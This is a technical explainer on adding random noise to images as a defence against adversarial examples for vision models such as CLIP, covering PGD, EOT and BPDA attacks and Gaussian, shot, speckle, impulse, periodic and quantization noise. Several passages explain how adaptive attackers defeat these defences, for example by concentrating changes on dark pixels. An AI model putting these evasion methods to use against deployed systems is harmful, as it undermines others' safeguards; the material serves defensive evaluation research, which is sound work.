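# Random noise added to images as a defence for vision models: Gaussian, impulse, shot, speckle, periodic and quantization noise

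## How a noise defence works and how it is tested

A computer vision model can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. An image changed in this way on purpose is called an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the model labels wrongly. A noise defence randomly alters the pixels of every incoming image before the model processes it. The defender hopes the noise will damage the attacker's precisely fitted pattern more than the picture itself.

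The defender adds this noise to the pixels when the model is in use and does not change the model's weights. Adding noise to the training images is a separate technique, and a weak defence by itself. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained networks on noisy handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for networks trained without noise.

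### From pixels to a decision

A colour photograph at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. Image files store each value on a scale from 0 to 255. Most software rescales this to run from 0 to 1, so papers write small changes as fractions such as 4/255, which means four steps on the original scale. In the simplest noise defence, the defender adds a separate random number to each value and sets any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

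The noisy image then enters an image encoder, a neural network that turns it into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that later steps use in place of the image. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists object detection, segmentation and classification among the tasks that run on such embeddings. Chat models use them too. For example, LLaVA connects the image encoder from another model, CLIP, to a language model.

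Much current work on noise defences uses CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that maps images and text into the same embedding space. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes how CLIP labels an image. The user writes a short text for each class name, and CLIP converts the image and the texts to embeddings, all scaled to length 1. The software then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the image's embedding and each text's, and assigns the label of the closest text. The label depends on the image only through its embedding, so an attacker who moves the embedding far enough controls the label. The paper also measures latent drift, the straight-line distance between the embedding of an image and that of a copy with random noise added.

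A defender can run one noisy copy of an image through the model and accept its answer. This adds almost no computation, but the answer depends on the random noise, so the same photograph submitted twice may receive two different labels. The defender can instead make many noisy copies and combine the results. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the model labels each copy separately and the most common label is chosen. The paper's experiments used 500 copies for each vote. With Gaussian noise, this procedure is called randomized smoothing and can carry a mathematical guarantee.

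A vote needs a fixed list of labels, and an image search or a chat model has none. The defender can instead average the embeddings of the noisy copies and hand the average to whatever comes next. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, build their defence on this average. It also saves computation, since only the encoder has to run many times, while a vote repeats the whole model. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, go a step further. They start from the embedding of the image as it arrived, f, compute the average over noisy copies, f_avg, and use

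f + α (f_avg − f).

Setting α = 1 gives the average. A larger α moves the embedding past the average along the same line, on the assumption that the noise has undone only part of the attacker's displacement.

The more noisy copies a defence combines, the less random its answer becomes. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that when class scores are averaged, the random defence and the model together amount to one fixed classifier, whose score is the expected score over the noise. Any protection such a defence gives therefore can't come from the attacker's inability to guess which noise will be drawn.

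### The attack and the scores

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, so tests limit how much the attacker may change the image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that the attacker may add to or subtract from any one pixel value. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) follows the public benchmark RobustBench in using 4/255 for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10.

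Work on guarantees often limits the overall length of the change instead, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The two kinds of limit are not interchangeable, because a change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 photograph is invisible or nearly so but has a length of about 6.1.

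The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a yardstick. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss L, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in the harmful direction, brings back to the limit any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

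x_next = Π [ x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ]

Here y is the correct label and Π brings the image back within the budget. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. Important details vary between implementations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on pictures of clothing, uses 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, starts from three random points, and counts the image as lost if any of the three runs succeeds. For five images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, they were attacking fixed networks, and random noise in front of a network makes the gradient random.

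Two percentages summarise how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly with the defence switched on, and it shows how much the noise harms accuracy in ordinary use. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, for a stated attack and budget. Gao and colleagues use a different denominator in their theoretical analysis, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model gets 80 of 100 clean images right, and only 40 of those 80 stay right under attack, its robust accuracy is 40% by the usual measure and 50% by theirs.

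Measured robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. As Cohen and colleagues note, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example, and a stronger attack may find one.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget for a noise defence. An unaware attacker has the model's weights but builds the attack against the undefended model, and the defender then adds noise to the finished image. Malik and colleagues state that they test *ReACT-CLIP* this way. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and includes it when building the attack. Athalye and colleagues specify that this attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw. A query-only attacker has no weights and can only submit images and see the model's outputs.

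Papers use "white-box" for both the unaware and the adaptive attacker. Athalye and colleagues use it only for an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the defence, while the *ReACT-CLIP* paper uses it for an attacker with access to the classifier alone. A table headed "white-box robustness" may therefore report either test, and a defence that withstands the unaware attacker can fail completely against the adaptive one.

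Which attacker is realistic depends on the system. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their weights, and think rate limits can largely stop attackers who can only query the model. They worry more about transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the image on a substitute model and submits it once. An attacker who does this without modelling the noise is a weaker version of the unaware attacker. But the argument from secrecy doesn't hold for a system that adds noise to the input of a public encoder such as CLIP, because anyone can download the encoder's weights. Such a system can keep only its defence secret, and an attacker may guess it.

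Adaptive attackers rely on two techniques. The first, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles randomness by averaging over it. At each PGD step, the attacker draws the noise many times, computes the gradient for each draw, and follows the average. The resulting image works against the noise in general rather than against one particular draw. An attack with k steps and m draws per step needs k × m gradient computations, m times as many as the same attack without EOT.

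Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker handle steps that have no useful gradient. Rounding is a simple example, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker uses the real rounding step to compute the model's answer, then replaces it with a smooth function (often one that returns its input unchanged) to compute the gradient.

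Random defences are easy to test badly. *Stochastic Security* reports that evaluations typically average over about 10 to 30 draws, and argues that attackers need enough draws to approximate the expected score before they declare success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, calls random ones notoriously difficult to evaluate and finds that randomness rarely helps unless it has a principled role in the design.

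### A worked example: the linear model

A simple linear classifier shows why random noise and an attack of the same size have different effects. It multiplies each of the image's d = 150,528 values by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total, s(x) = w·x + b. In this example, every weight has the same size m, but some are positive and others are negative.

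The attacker may move each value by ε and knows the sign of each weight, so every move can push the score the same way, for a total shift of ε·m·d. As Goodfellow and colleagues argue, the change to each pixel stays tiny while the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. If coin flips decide whether to add or subtract ε instead, the pushes mostly cancel. The total shift then averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε·m·√d. The attacker's shift is larger than this by a factor of √d, or about 388.

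With m = 1 and ε = 4/255, the attack moves the score by 2,361, while the coin flips typically move it by 6.1. Only about one draw of coin flips in 20,000 would move the score even a hundredth as far as the attack does in the harmful direction. A model can therefore withstand random noise of a given size almost perfectly and still fail against an attack of the same size, so good performance on noisy photographs is weak evidence of security.

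The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. If they follow a bell curve, it drops to about 310, which doesn't change the conclusion. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) analysed a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs and found it at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to an attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d relation still holds when the boundary between the classes curves only mildly, and their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. They also showed that an attacker confined to a randomly chosen hundredth of the available dimensions can still fool a linear classifier with a change about ten times the smallest possible one.

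Now let the defender add noise η to an image that already carries the attacker's change δ. The score becomes

s(x + δ + η) = s(x) + w·δ + w·η.

If the noise has zero mean, the last term averages to nothing and the attacker's 2,361 stays exactly where it was. More noise doesn't help. Coin flips of 48/255, twelve times the attack's budget, widen the typical scatter to 73 and leave the centre alone. Voting fares no better, as Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise and any two-class linear classifier: most noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the image they came from, so the vote returns the label the model would have given without noise. A single noisy copy may land back on the correct side by luck, but less than half the time, and clean images near the boundary run a matching risk of landing on the wrong one. (Noise that replaces or rounds pixel values, instead of adding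 something with zero mean, falls outside this calculation.)

Any real recovery must therefore come from a network's non-linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along straight lines away from an image and found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small change, with more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. This result counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that near-linearity explains adversarial examples, and it means that noise could produce a real recovery.

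*Beyond False Stability*, by Malik and colleagues, suggests that an attack on CLIP drives the embedding into a small, fragile pocket away from the region that ordinary images occupy. Weak noise leaves it in the pocket. Strong noise moves it out, but leaves the embedding of a clean image near others of its kind. The attacks in that study used PGD against CLIP without the noise, so the optimization did not favour a stable pocket over a fragile one. An attacker who uses EOT averages the loss over draws of the noise. Only a wrong answer that persists across the draws raises that average, so the optimization then favours a stable pocket.

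## Gaussian, shot and speckle noise: random changes in brightness

Researchers often take formulas for simulated noise from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Gaussian and shot noise are among the 15, and speckle noise is an additional type for checking models during development. The benchmark measures average accuracy under ordinary damage, which Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish from accuracy under the worst small change an attacker can find.

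Defence designers use the same noises. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, put all three into a pool of 33 random transformations. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still includes the three noises in its tests of vision-language models.

The formulas below follow an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code in the software library YAMLE. The code applies noise to pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), then clips the result to that range.

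### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value:

x′ = x + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

σ sets the strength of the noise, and about two thirds of the draws lie within σ of zero. For full-size photographs, ImageNet-C uses σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The smallest value is about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, five times an attack budget of 4/255. For 32 × 32 pixel images, the code uses weaker noise, with σ from 0.04 to 0.10.

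The formula imitates noise that arises inside the camera. The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, EMVA (2021), describes how a sensor turns photons into electrons, converts their charge to a voltage, amplifies it and digitizes the result. The read-out and amplifier circuits add normally distributed noise whose size doesn't depend on the light. Heat also frees electrons, even in complete darkness, and more of them appear with longer exposures and usually with higher temperatures. The number of these thermal electrons follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and is close to a normal distribution when the counts are large. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light, where this constant noise is large compared with the signal.

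A larger simplification is that the software adds noise to a finished photograph. The EMVA model covers only sensors that respond linearly to light, before any processing that links the noise in neighbouring pixels, such as denoising, sharpening or debayering (filling in the two colours that each pixel of a colour sensor didn't measure). These steps tend to turn real camera noise into soft blotches, while software noise is independent from one pixel to the next. A defence doesn't need realistic noise, but its designer can't assume that grainy photographs in a model's training data contain noise like the software's.

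Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 hides the attack in any single pixel, where it is typically almost eight times as large as a change of 4/255. But over the whole image, in the linear model of the previous section, this noise typically moves the score by only about 47, a fiftieth as much as the attack does. The bell shape of the noise distribution seems to matter little. On CLIP, Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between weak and strong noise whether the noise was Gaussian or uniform.

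### Shot noise

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average might collect 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next, even if the scene and the camera don't change. EMVA's standard attributes this variation, called shot noise, to the laws of physics and treats it as equal for all types of cameras. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a count that averages N typically differs from N by about √N.

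The software version draws a count k from a Poisson distribution with mean λx and divides by λ:

x′ = k/λ, which has mean x and standard deviation √(x/λ).

Here λ is the average number of photons that the simulated sensor detects at a fully white pixel. A smaller λ gives stronger noise, unlike a smaller σ. ImageNet-C uses λ = 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3. At λ = 60, a mid-grey pixel receives 30 photons on average, and the count typically differs from that average by 5.5, or 18%. With an average of 10,000 photons, the typical difference is 1%, so even the benchmark's mildest setting represents a very dark scene. At λ = 3, the only possible values after clipping are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a network design inspired by the Game of Life, uses λ values as low as 0.4, where two thirds of the values in a pure white area turn black.

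An attacker who brightens a pixel by 4/255 raises its expected count by 0.94 photons at λ = 60 and by 0.05 photons at λ = 3. The change usually can't be detected in a single draw, but averaging many draws still reveals all of it.

The formula also adds noise that varies much more between bright and dark areas than the shot noise already in a photograph. It assumes pixel values are proportional to light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a curve fairly close to the square root of the light, which gives shadows more of the 256 steps. On an exact square-root curve, shot noise has nearly the same spread, 1/(2√λ), at every brightness except the very darkest, where the counts are too small for the approximation.

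Software packages also set λ differently, so "Poisson noise" doesn't define a defence unless λ is known. In MATLAB's *imnoise* function, λ depends on how the image is stored. For ordinary 8-bit images, the function uses each pixel value as the mean count, which makes λ = 255. For double-precision images, it uses λ = 10¹². Converting an 8-bit photograph to double precision before adding noise therefore makes the noise about 63,000 times weaker, which is effectively none. The Python library scikit-image sets λ by counting the distinct values in the image and rounding up to a power of two. A greyscale photograph with 200 distinct values gets λ = 256. If resizing raises the number to 50,000, λ becomes 65,536 and the noise is 16 times weaker.

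### Speckle noise

Speckle comes from the illumination and the surface, and the sensor plays no part in it. In the early 1960s, researchers working with the first commercial continuous-wave lasers noticed that a laser spot on paper or a wall looked grainy. Goodman (2020) gives the explanation in *Speckle phenomena in optics*. Most surfaces are rough on the scale of a wavelength of light, so each microscopic facet sends back a wave with its own random phase. The waves reaching a given point add up to

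A = (1/√N) (a₁e^{iφ₁} + a₂e^{iφ₂} + … + a_N e^{iφ_N}),

where a is the strength of each wave and φ its phase. The brightness is |A|². Where the waves happen to agree, the point is bright, and where they cancel, it is dark. Radar and ultrasound images have speckle for the same reason, because both methods send out waves with a definite phase. Sunlight and ordinary lamps mix so many unrelated waves that the pattern averages out, so speckle noise on a holiday photograph simulates nothing that happened in the camera.

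Speckle multiplies the true brightness I by a random factor S with mean 1. *New wavelet-based superresolution algorithm for speckle reduction in SAR images* (2016), a paper on synthetic-aperture radar, rewrites the product as a sum:

I·S = I + I·(S − 1).

The common software formula has the same form:

x′ = x + x·n, with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The strength σ is now relative to the pixel's brightness x, so the noise has standard deviation σx. ImageNet-C uses σ = 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6.

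The formula correctly multiplies brightness by a random factor, but it uses the wrong distribution for that factor. In a radar intensity image made from a single measurement (a "look"), S follows an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, well above the strongest setting in ImageNet-C. The distribution is also lopsided, with 63% of pixels darker than the true value and a few several times brighter. Radar operators reduce speckle by averaging several looks. *Speckle Reduction using Stochastic Distances* (2012) models the average of L independent looks with a gamma distribution, whose standard deviation is 1/√L. A setting of σ = 0.2 therefore matches the spread of a 25-look image, and σ = 0.6 matches that of an image with about three looks. A bell curve approximates the gamma distribution fairly well at 25 looks but poorly at three, and at σ = 0.6 about 5% of draws from the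 bell curve make the brightness negative, which can't happen with real speckle.

MathWorks's default draws n from a uniform distribution with variance 0.05 instead of a bell curve, so the factor 1 + n always lies between 0.61 and 1.39. The software formulas also use a new factor for every pixel and colour, whereas real speckle forms grains that can cover several pixels and stay the same from one exposure to the next as long as nothing moves.

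For a pixel that carries an attacker's change δ, the formula gives

(x + δ)(1 + n) = x + δ + xn + δn.

Here too, the noise leaves the change intact on average. The term δn makes the change vary by about 20% of its size at σ = 0.2, which hardly matters. Nearly all the disturbance comes from xn, whose size depends on the pixel's original brightness.

### The same noise on bright and dark pixels

For a defender, the three noises differ mainly in how their strength depends on brightness. The table compares the noise on mid-grey, dark and black pixels, using strengths from the lower end of the ImageNet-C range. Noise values are standard deviations before clipping, and the last two columns divide an attack of 4/255 by these values.

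| Noise | Pixel at 0.5 | Pixel at 0.1 | Pixel at 0 | Attack ÷ noise at 0.5 | Attack ÷ noise at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shot, λ = 60 | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Speckle, σ = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

Gaussian, shot and speckle noise are nearly interchangeable on the mid-grey pixel. On the dark pixel, Gaussian noise is six times as strong as speckle noise, and the attacker's change is almost as large as the speckle noise meant to hide it.

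Speckle leaves a black pixel unchanged. If an attacker has raised that pixel to 4/255, speckle at σ = 0.2 typically moves it to between 3.2/255 and 4.8/255, so the change survives nearly intact. Shot noise disrupts the change more, because the raised pixel has an expected count of 0.94 photons and gets none in 39% of draws. The typical error from shot noise is about 4/255, the same size as the change.

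An attacker who doesn't know about the noise still benefits from this, since PGD usually changes dark pixels as much as bright ones. An adaptive attacker can target the dark pixels deliberately. Suppose a tenth of the picture is black, the rest is mid-grey, and the attacker changes only the black part. Black pixels can only get brighter, so about half of them are useful. In the linear model, changing them still moves the score by 118, while speckle at σ = 0.2 on the grey pixels typically moves it by 37. An attacker whose limit is on the overall length of the change, rather than on each pixel, could put the whole change in the dark areas.

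Real networks may rely less on dark backgrounds than this linear model does, so the calculation shows only that they might be vulnerable there. But Fawzi and colleagues' result in the previous section, on attackers confined to a random hundredth of the available dimensions, suggests that an attack can succeed by changing only a small part of the image.

Tests of average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored seven networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, on ImageNet-C by dividing each network's errors by AlexNet's. Each network's scores for Gaussian and shot noise differed by at most two percentage points. ResNet-50 made 80% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian noise and 82% as many under shot noise. Dividing by AlexNet's errors would hide any difference between the two noises that affected every network equally. More importantly, the test didn't include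 an attacker who looked for dark parts of the image to alter.

There is a simple remedy, which real sensors already contain. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021), a method for removing camera noise, uses the standard combined model, in which a pixel has both shot noise and Gaussian read-out noise. On the 0 to 1 scale, the variance is

x/λ + σ².

The second term keeps the standard deviation of the noise from falling below σ. With λ = 60 and σ = 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.10 at mid-grey, 0.057 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.04 at black. Adding the same Gaussian noise to speckle also ensures that black pixels receive some noise.

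### Clipping at black and white

All three noises have zero mean until the software clips the result. *Noisier2Noise* (2019), another denoising paper, gives the reasons for clipping: light can't be negative, sensors saturate, and common file formats store only 256 levels. Clipping distorts the noise considerably for pixels near the limits.

Clipping makes a black pixel brighter on average under Gaussian noise. Half the draws are negative and are set back to 0, while the positive half stay, so the average rises by about 0.4σ. At σ = 0.12 this is 0.048, or 12 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, three times the attacker's budget. A white pixel darkens by the same amount, a pixel at 0.1 brightens by 3.5 steps, and a mid-grey pixel's average stays the same. Clipping also reduces the noise. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), which presents a method for synthesizing camera noise and film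 grain, gives the reduction at exactly black or white as 29%, measured as the spread around the original value.

Shot noise never produces values below black, because a count can't be negative, and speckle noise does so only on the rare draws below −1. Both are strongest at white, where values above the maximum have to be clipped. With the settings in the table, this clipping darkens a white pixel by an average of 13 steps under shot noise and 20 under speckle.

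More noisy copies don't remove this bias. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) plots the effect for a Nexus 6P phone at a high light-sensitivity setting (ISO 6400). Near the clipping limits, the average of the clipped observations differs greatly from the true brightness. A defence that votes or averages embeddings over hundreds of copies keeps the bias too, because every copy is drawn from the same biased distribution. The model consistently receives a picture with greyer blacks, duller whites, or both.

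Clipping weakens the attack in these places. When an attacker raises a black pixel by 4 steps, the average after clipped Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12 rises by only about 2, because the change has no effect on draws that still end up below zero. At white, all three noises roughly halve a small change. Everywhere else, the attacker's change survives in full on average. Even at black and white pixels, clipping helps the defender little, because it shrinks the picture's own faint detail by the same factor.

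A defender can leave the noisy values unclipped, since a neural network accepts numbers outside the range. *Noisier2Noise* trains and tests its denoiser this way in its main experiments, and scikit-image has an option to turn clipping off. This removes the bias, but an encoder trained on ordinary images then receives values that no image file contains. The guarantee of randomized smoothing holds with or without clipping, because clipping can be treated as the first step of the classifier.

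The order of operations matters more for speckle. Most encoders expect normalized pixels, which the software produces by subtracting the average brightness of the training images and dividing by their spread. *ConwayNet* adds its noise before normalizing. If a defender normalizes first, a pixel of average brightness has the value 0 and a black pixel has a value of about −2, so multiplicative noise barely changes mid-greys and changes black and white most.

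## Impulse, periodic and quantization noise: replaced pixels, patterns and rounding

Impulse noise replaces the values of a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas Gaussian, shot and speckle noise slightly alter nearly every pixel.

### Impulse noise

Impulse noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, as if someone had sprinkled salt and pepper over the picture:

x′ = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and x otherwise.

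The parameter p is the share of pixels that the software replaces. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) call 5% mild, 10% moderate and 20% strong. They say the noise simulates faulty sensors and bit errors in transmission.

Simulated impulse noise only roughly matches real faults. A dead pixel stays black and a "hot" pixel can turn white in a long exposure, but both are in the same place in every photograph, while the software picks new places each time. A bit error can flip any of the eight bits that store a value. Changing the highest bit turns 100 into 228, and changing the lowest turns it into 101, so a bit error rarely produces pure black or white.

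A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so impulse noise with p = 5% replaces about 2,500 of them. This erases the attacker's change at those pixels, because the new values don't depend on the old ones, but leaves it intact at the other 95%.

In the linear model of the first section, an attack of 4/255 moved the score by 2,361. Erasing 5% of it leaves 2,243. The specks themselves typically move the score of a mid-grey picture by about 43, close to the figure for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12. Combining many noisy copies doesn't help much either, because a pixel's average over all possible draws is

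0.95x + 0.025.

This is the same picture with 5% less contrast. The attack has shrunk by 5%, along with everything else in the picture. To halve the attack this way, a defender would have to replace half the pixels, which would also halve the contrast.

A real network may react to the specks more strongly than this. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small squares and turn each square into one unit of input. With squares of 14 × 14 pixels, a common size, p = 5% puts about ten specks in each. The noise therefore disturbs almost every square while erasing only a twentieth of the attack. Any further protection has to come from the network's response to the specks, which also affects unattacked pictures. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that networks trained only on clean CIFAR-10 pictures did poorly on specked ones, and that adding specks to a tenth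 of the training pictures brought most of the available improvement.

*Robust and Efficient Interference Neural Networks for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes a defence that adds white noise, salt-and-pepper noise and a background image to every picture, both in training and in use. The paper argues from the associative law of addition that the noise absorbs the attacker's change. But (x + δ) + n equals x + (δ + n), so regrouping the sum leaves δ in place. Impulse noise does remove the change, but only in the share p of pixels it replaces. If the defence works, its special training or the vote among its four sets of weights is a more likely reason.

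Some implementations turn whole pixels black or white, while others replace the red, green and blue values separately, which gives coloured specks. If 5% of values are replaced separately, about 14% of pixels have at least one value replaced, but the share of the attack erased is still 5%. Sitawarin and colleagues use salt, which brightens the picture on average, and pepper, which darkens it, as two separate transformations.

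None of this hinders an adaptive attacker much. The gradient passes unchanged through every pixel the noise doesn't replace, and averaging over many draws preserves 95% of the gradient at each pixel.

### Periodic noise

Many cameras use CMOS sensors, which read out one row of pixels at a time. If the supply voltage fluctuates during readout, all the pixels in a row become slightly brighter or darker together. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) describes the resulting horizontal bands. They appear equally on rows shielded from light, so they don't depend on the scene, although they are easiest to see in dark pictures. According to *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025), high frame rates can make the voltage fluctuate more, and row patterns are typically much stronger than column patterns.

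Steady interference produces regular bands. If a sensor reads 30,000 rows a second and the interference oscillates 1,500 times a second, the pattern repeats every 20 rows. The usual formula adds a sine wave:

x′ = x + A·sin(2πf(c·cos θ + r·sin θ) + φ),

where c and r are the pixel's column and row. The amplitude A sets the strength, f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, θ is the direction in which the wave runs, and the phase φ shifts the pattern sideways. The bands in the example have f = 0.05 and θ = 90°.

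Real banding is less regular than a simple wave. *The impact of bias row noise to photometric accuracy* (2023) measured a scientific sensor in which differences between rows made up most of the readout noise, and found some periodicity with characteristic frequencies. Instead of a wave, the camera model in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) draws a random offset for each row from a normal distribution and adds it to every pixel in that row.

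A sine wave is easy to recognise in a Fourier spectrum, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Software measures how much of a given wave the picture contains by multiplying the picture by that wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. If every wave completes a whole number of cycles across the picture, the positive and negative products of two waves with different frequencies cancel, while a wave multiplied by itself gives squares, which add up. Sine-wave noise therefore appears only at its own frequency.

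It appears there as two points, because a sine combines a positive and a negative frequency:

sin t = (e^{it} − e^{−it}) / 2i.

A sine pattern added to an image produces two mirrored peaks in the frequency spectrum, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) note in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that the spectrum of any real-valued image has this mirror symmetry. At 224 × 224 pixels, each of the sine's peaks is about 158 times as high as the typical value for Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square strength. EMVA uses such peaks to detect periodic patterns in cameras. Setting these two points in the spectrum to zero removes the pattern and very little of the image.

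For a defender, the wave has an obvious weakness: four random numbers determine the noise at every pixel, whereas Gaussian noise on a colour photograph of this size takes 150,528. If the defender fixes the amplitude, frequency and direction, only the phase is left, and

sin(t + φ) = cos φ · sin t + sin φ · cos t.

Every possible noise image is then a mixture of the same two patterns. An attacker using EOT can cover them well with perhaps eight evenly spaced phases. Randomizing all four numbers helps, but a grid of 10 amplitudes, 20 frequencies, 18 directions and 8 phases still has only 28,800 patterns. Mohammadi and colleagues' row offsets would give a defender 224 random numbers, which is more than a wave's four but far fewer than independent noise has.

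The wave also leaves the attacker's change in place on every pixel, and it averages to zero if its phase is random. In the linear model, it moves the score about as much as Gaussian noise of equal strength, provided the weights have no pattern. If the signs of the weights follow the wave, an amplitude of 4/255 moves the score by about 1,500, which is 64% as far as the full attack moves it.

Trained networks do have such patterns. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that in a simplified linear convolutional network, the input changes with the largest effect are waves. They then tested real networks on ImageNet photographs, tuning only the wave's frequency. A single wave with an amplitude of 10/255, the same for every picture, changed around 40% of the predictions, and one of 20/255 changed around 70%. Periodic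 noise needs an amplitude of about 43/255 to match the strength of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12, so a defender who adds it at that level could cause the errors an attacker wants.

Newer models are also more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time to pictures shown to two InternVL3 models, keeping the noise's overall strength constant. Noise at the frequencies the models were most sensitive to reduced accuracy substantially more than noise at other frequencies. A defender who picks the frequency at random will therefore sometimes pick a harmful one, but excluding the harmful frequencies reduces the randomness, which is already limited.

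There is little direct evidence on periodic noise as a defence. Sitawarin and colleagues' pool of 33 transformations includes seven noises, none of them periodic. Perlin noise, a smooth random texture used in computer graphics for smoke, is distantly related. In *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on pictures with this noise, then also added it to attacked pictures. Accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 22.74%, but the attack was built without the added noise. They call the method "not practical enough", and on the small CIFAR-10 pictures the added noise only lowered accuracy.

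### Quantization noise

A camera has to convert a continuous voltage into one of a limited number of levels. Software imitates this by rounding each pixel to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

x′ = Δ · round(x/Δ).

With b bits there are 2^b levels, so Δ = 1/(2^b − 1) on the 0 to 1 scale. The rounding error e lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If every error in that range is equally likely, the mean squared error is

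(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, integrating from −Δ/2 to Δ/2,

and its square root is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. EMVA's camera model includes this error as a separate noise source. In an ordinary 8-bit picture it amounts to 0.29 of a step, far too little to disturb an attack of four steps, so a defender has to round much more coarsely.

Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale (0, 17, 34 and so on). The typical error is then 4.9 steps, slightly more than the attacker's four. If the attacker raises a pixel by 4, it crosses the boundary between levels 85 and 102, at 93.5, only if it started at 90, 91, 92 or 93. The same holds at every boundary. If the picture's values are spread evenly, the change disappears on 13 pixels in 17 and becomes 17 steps on the other 4, so the average change is still 4/17 × 17 = 4 steps.

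So rounding turns a faint change everywhere into a strong change on about a quarter of the pixels. In the linear model, the attack still moves the score by 2,361 on average, with a typical scatter of only 11. The overall length of the change has doubled. A real network may still react less to scattered jumps than to the attacker's original pattern, but this calculation gives no reason to expect that.

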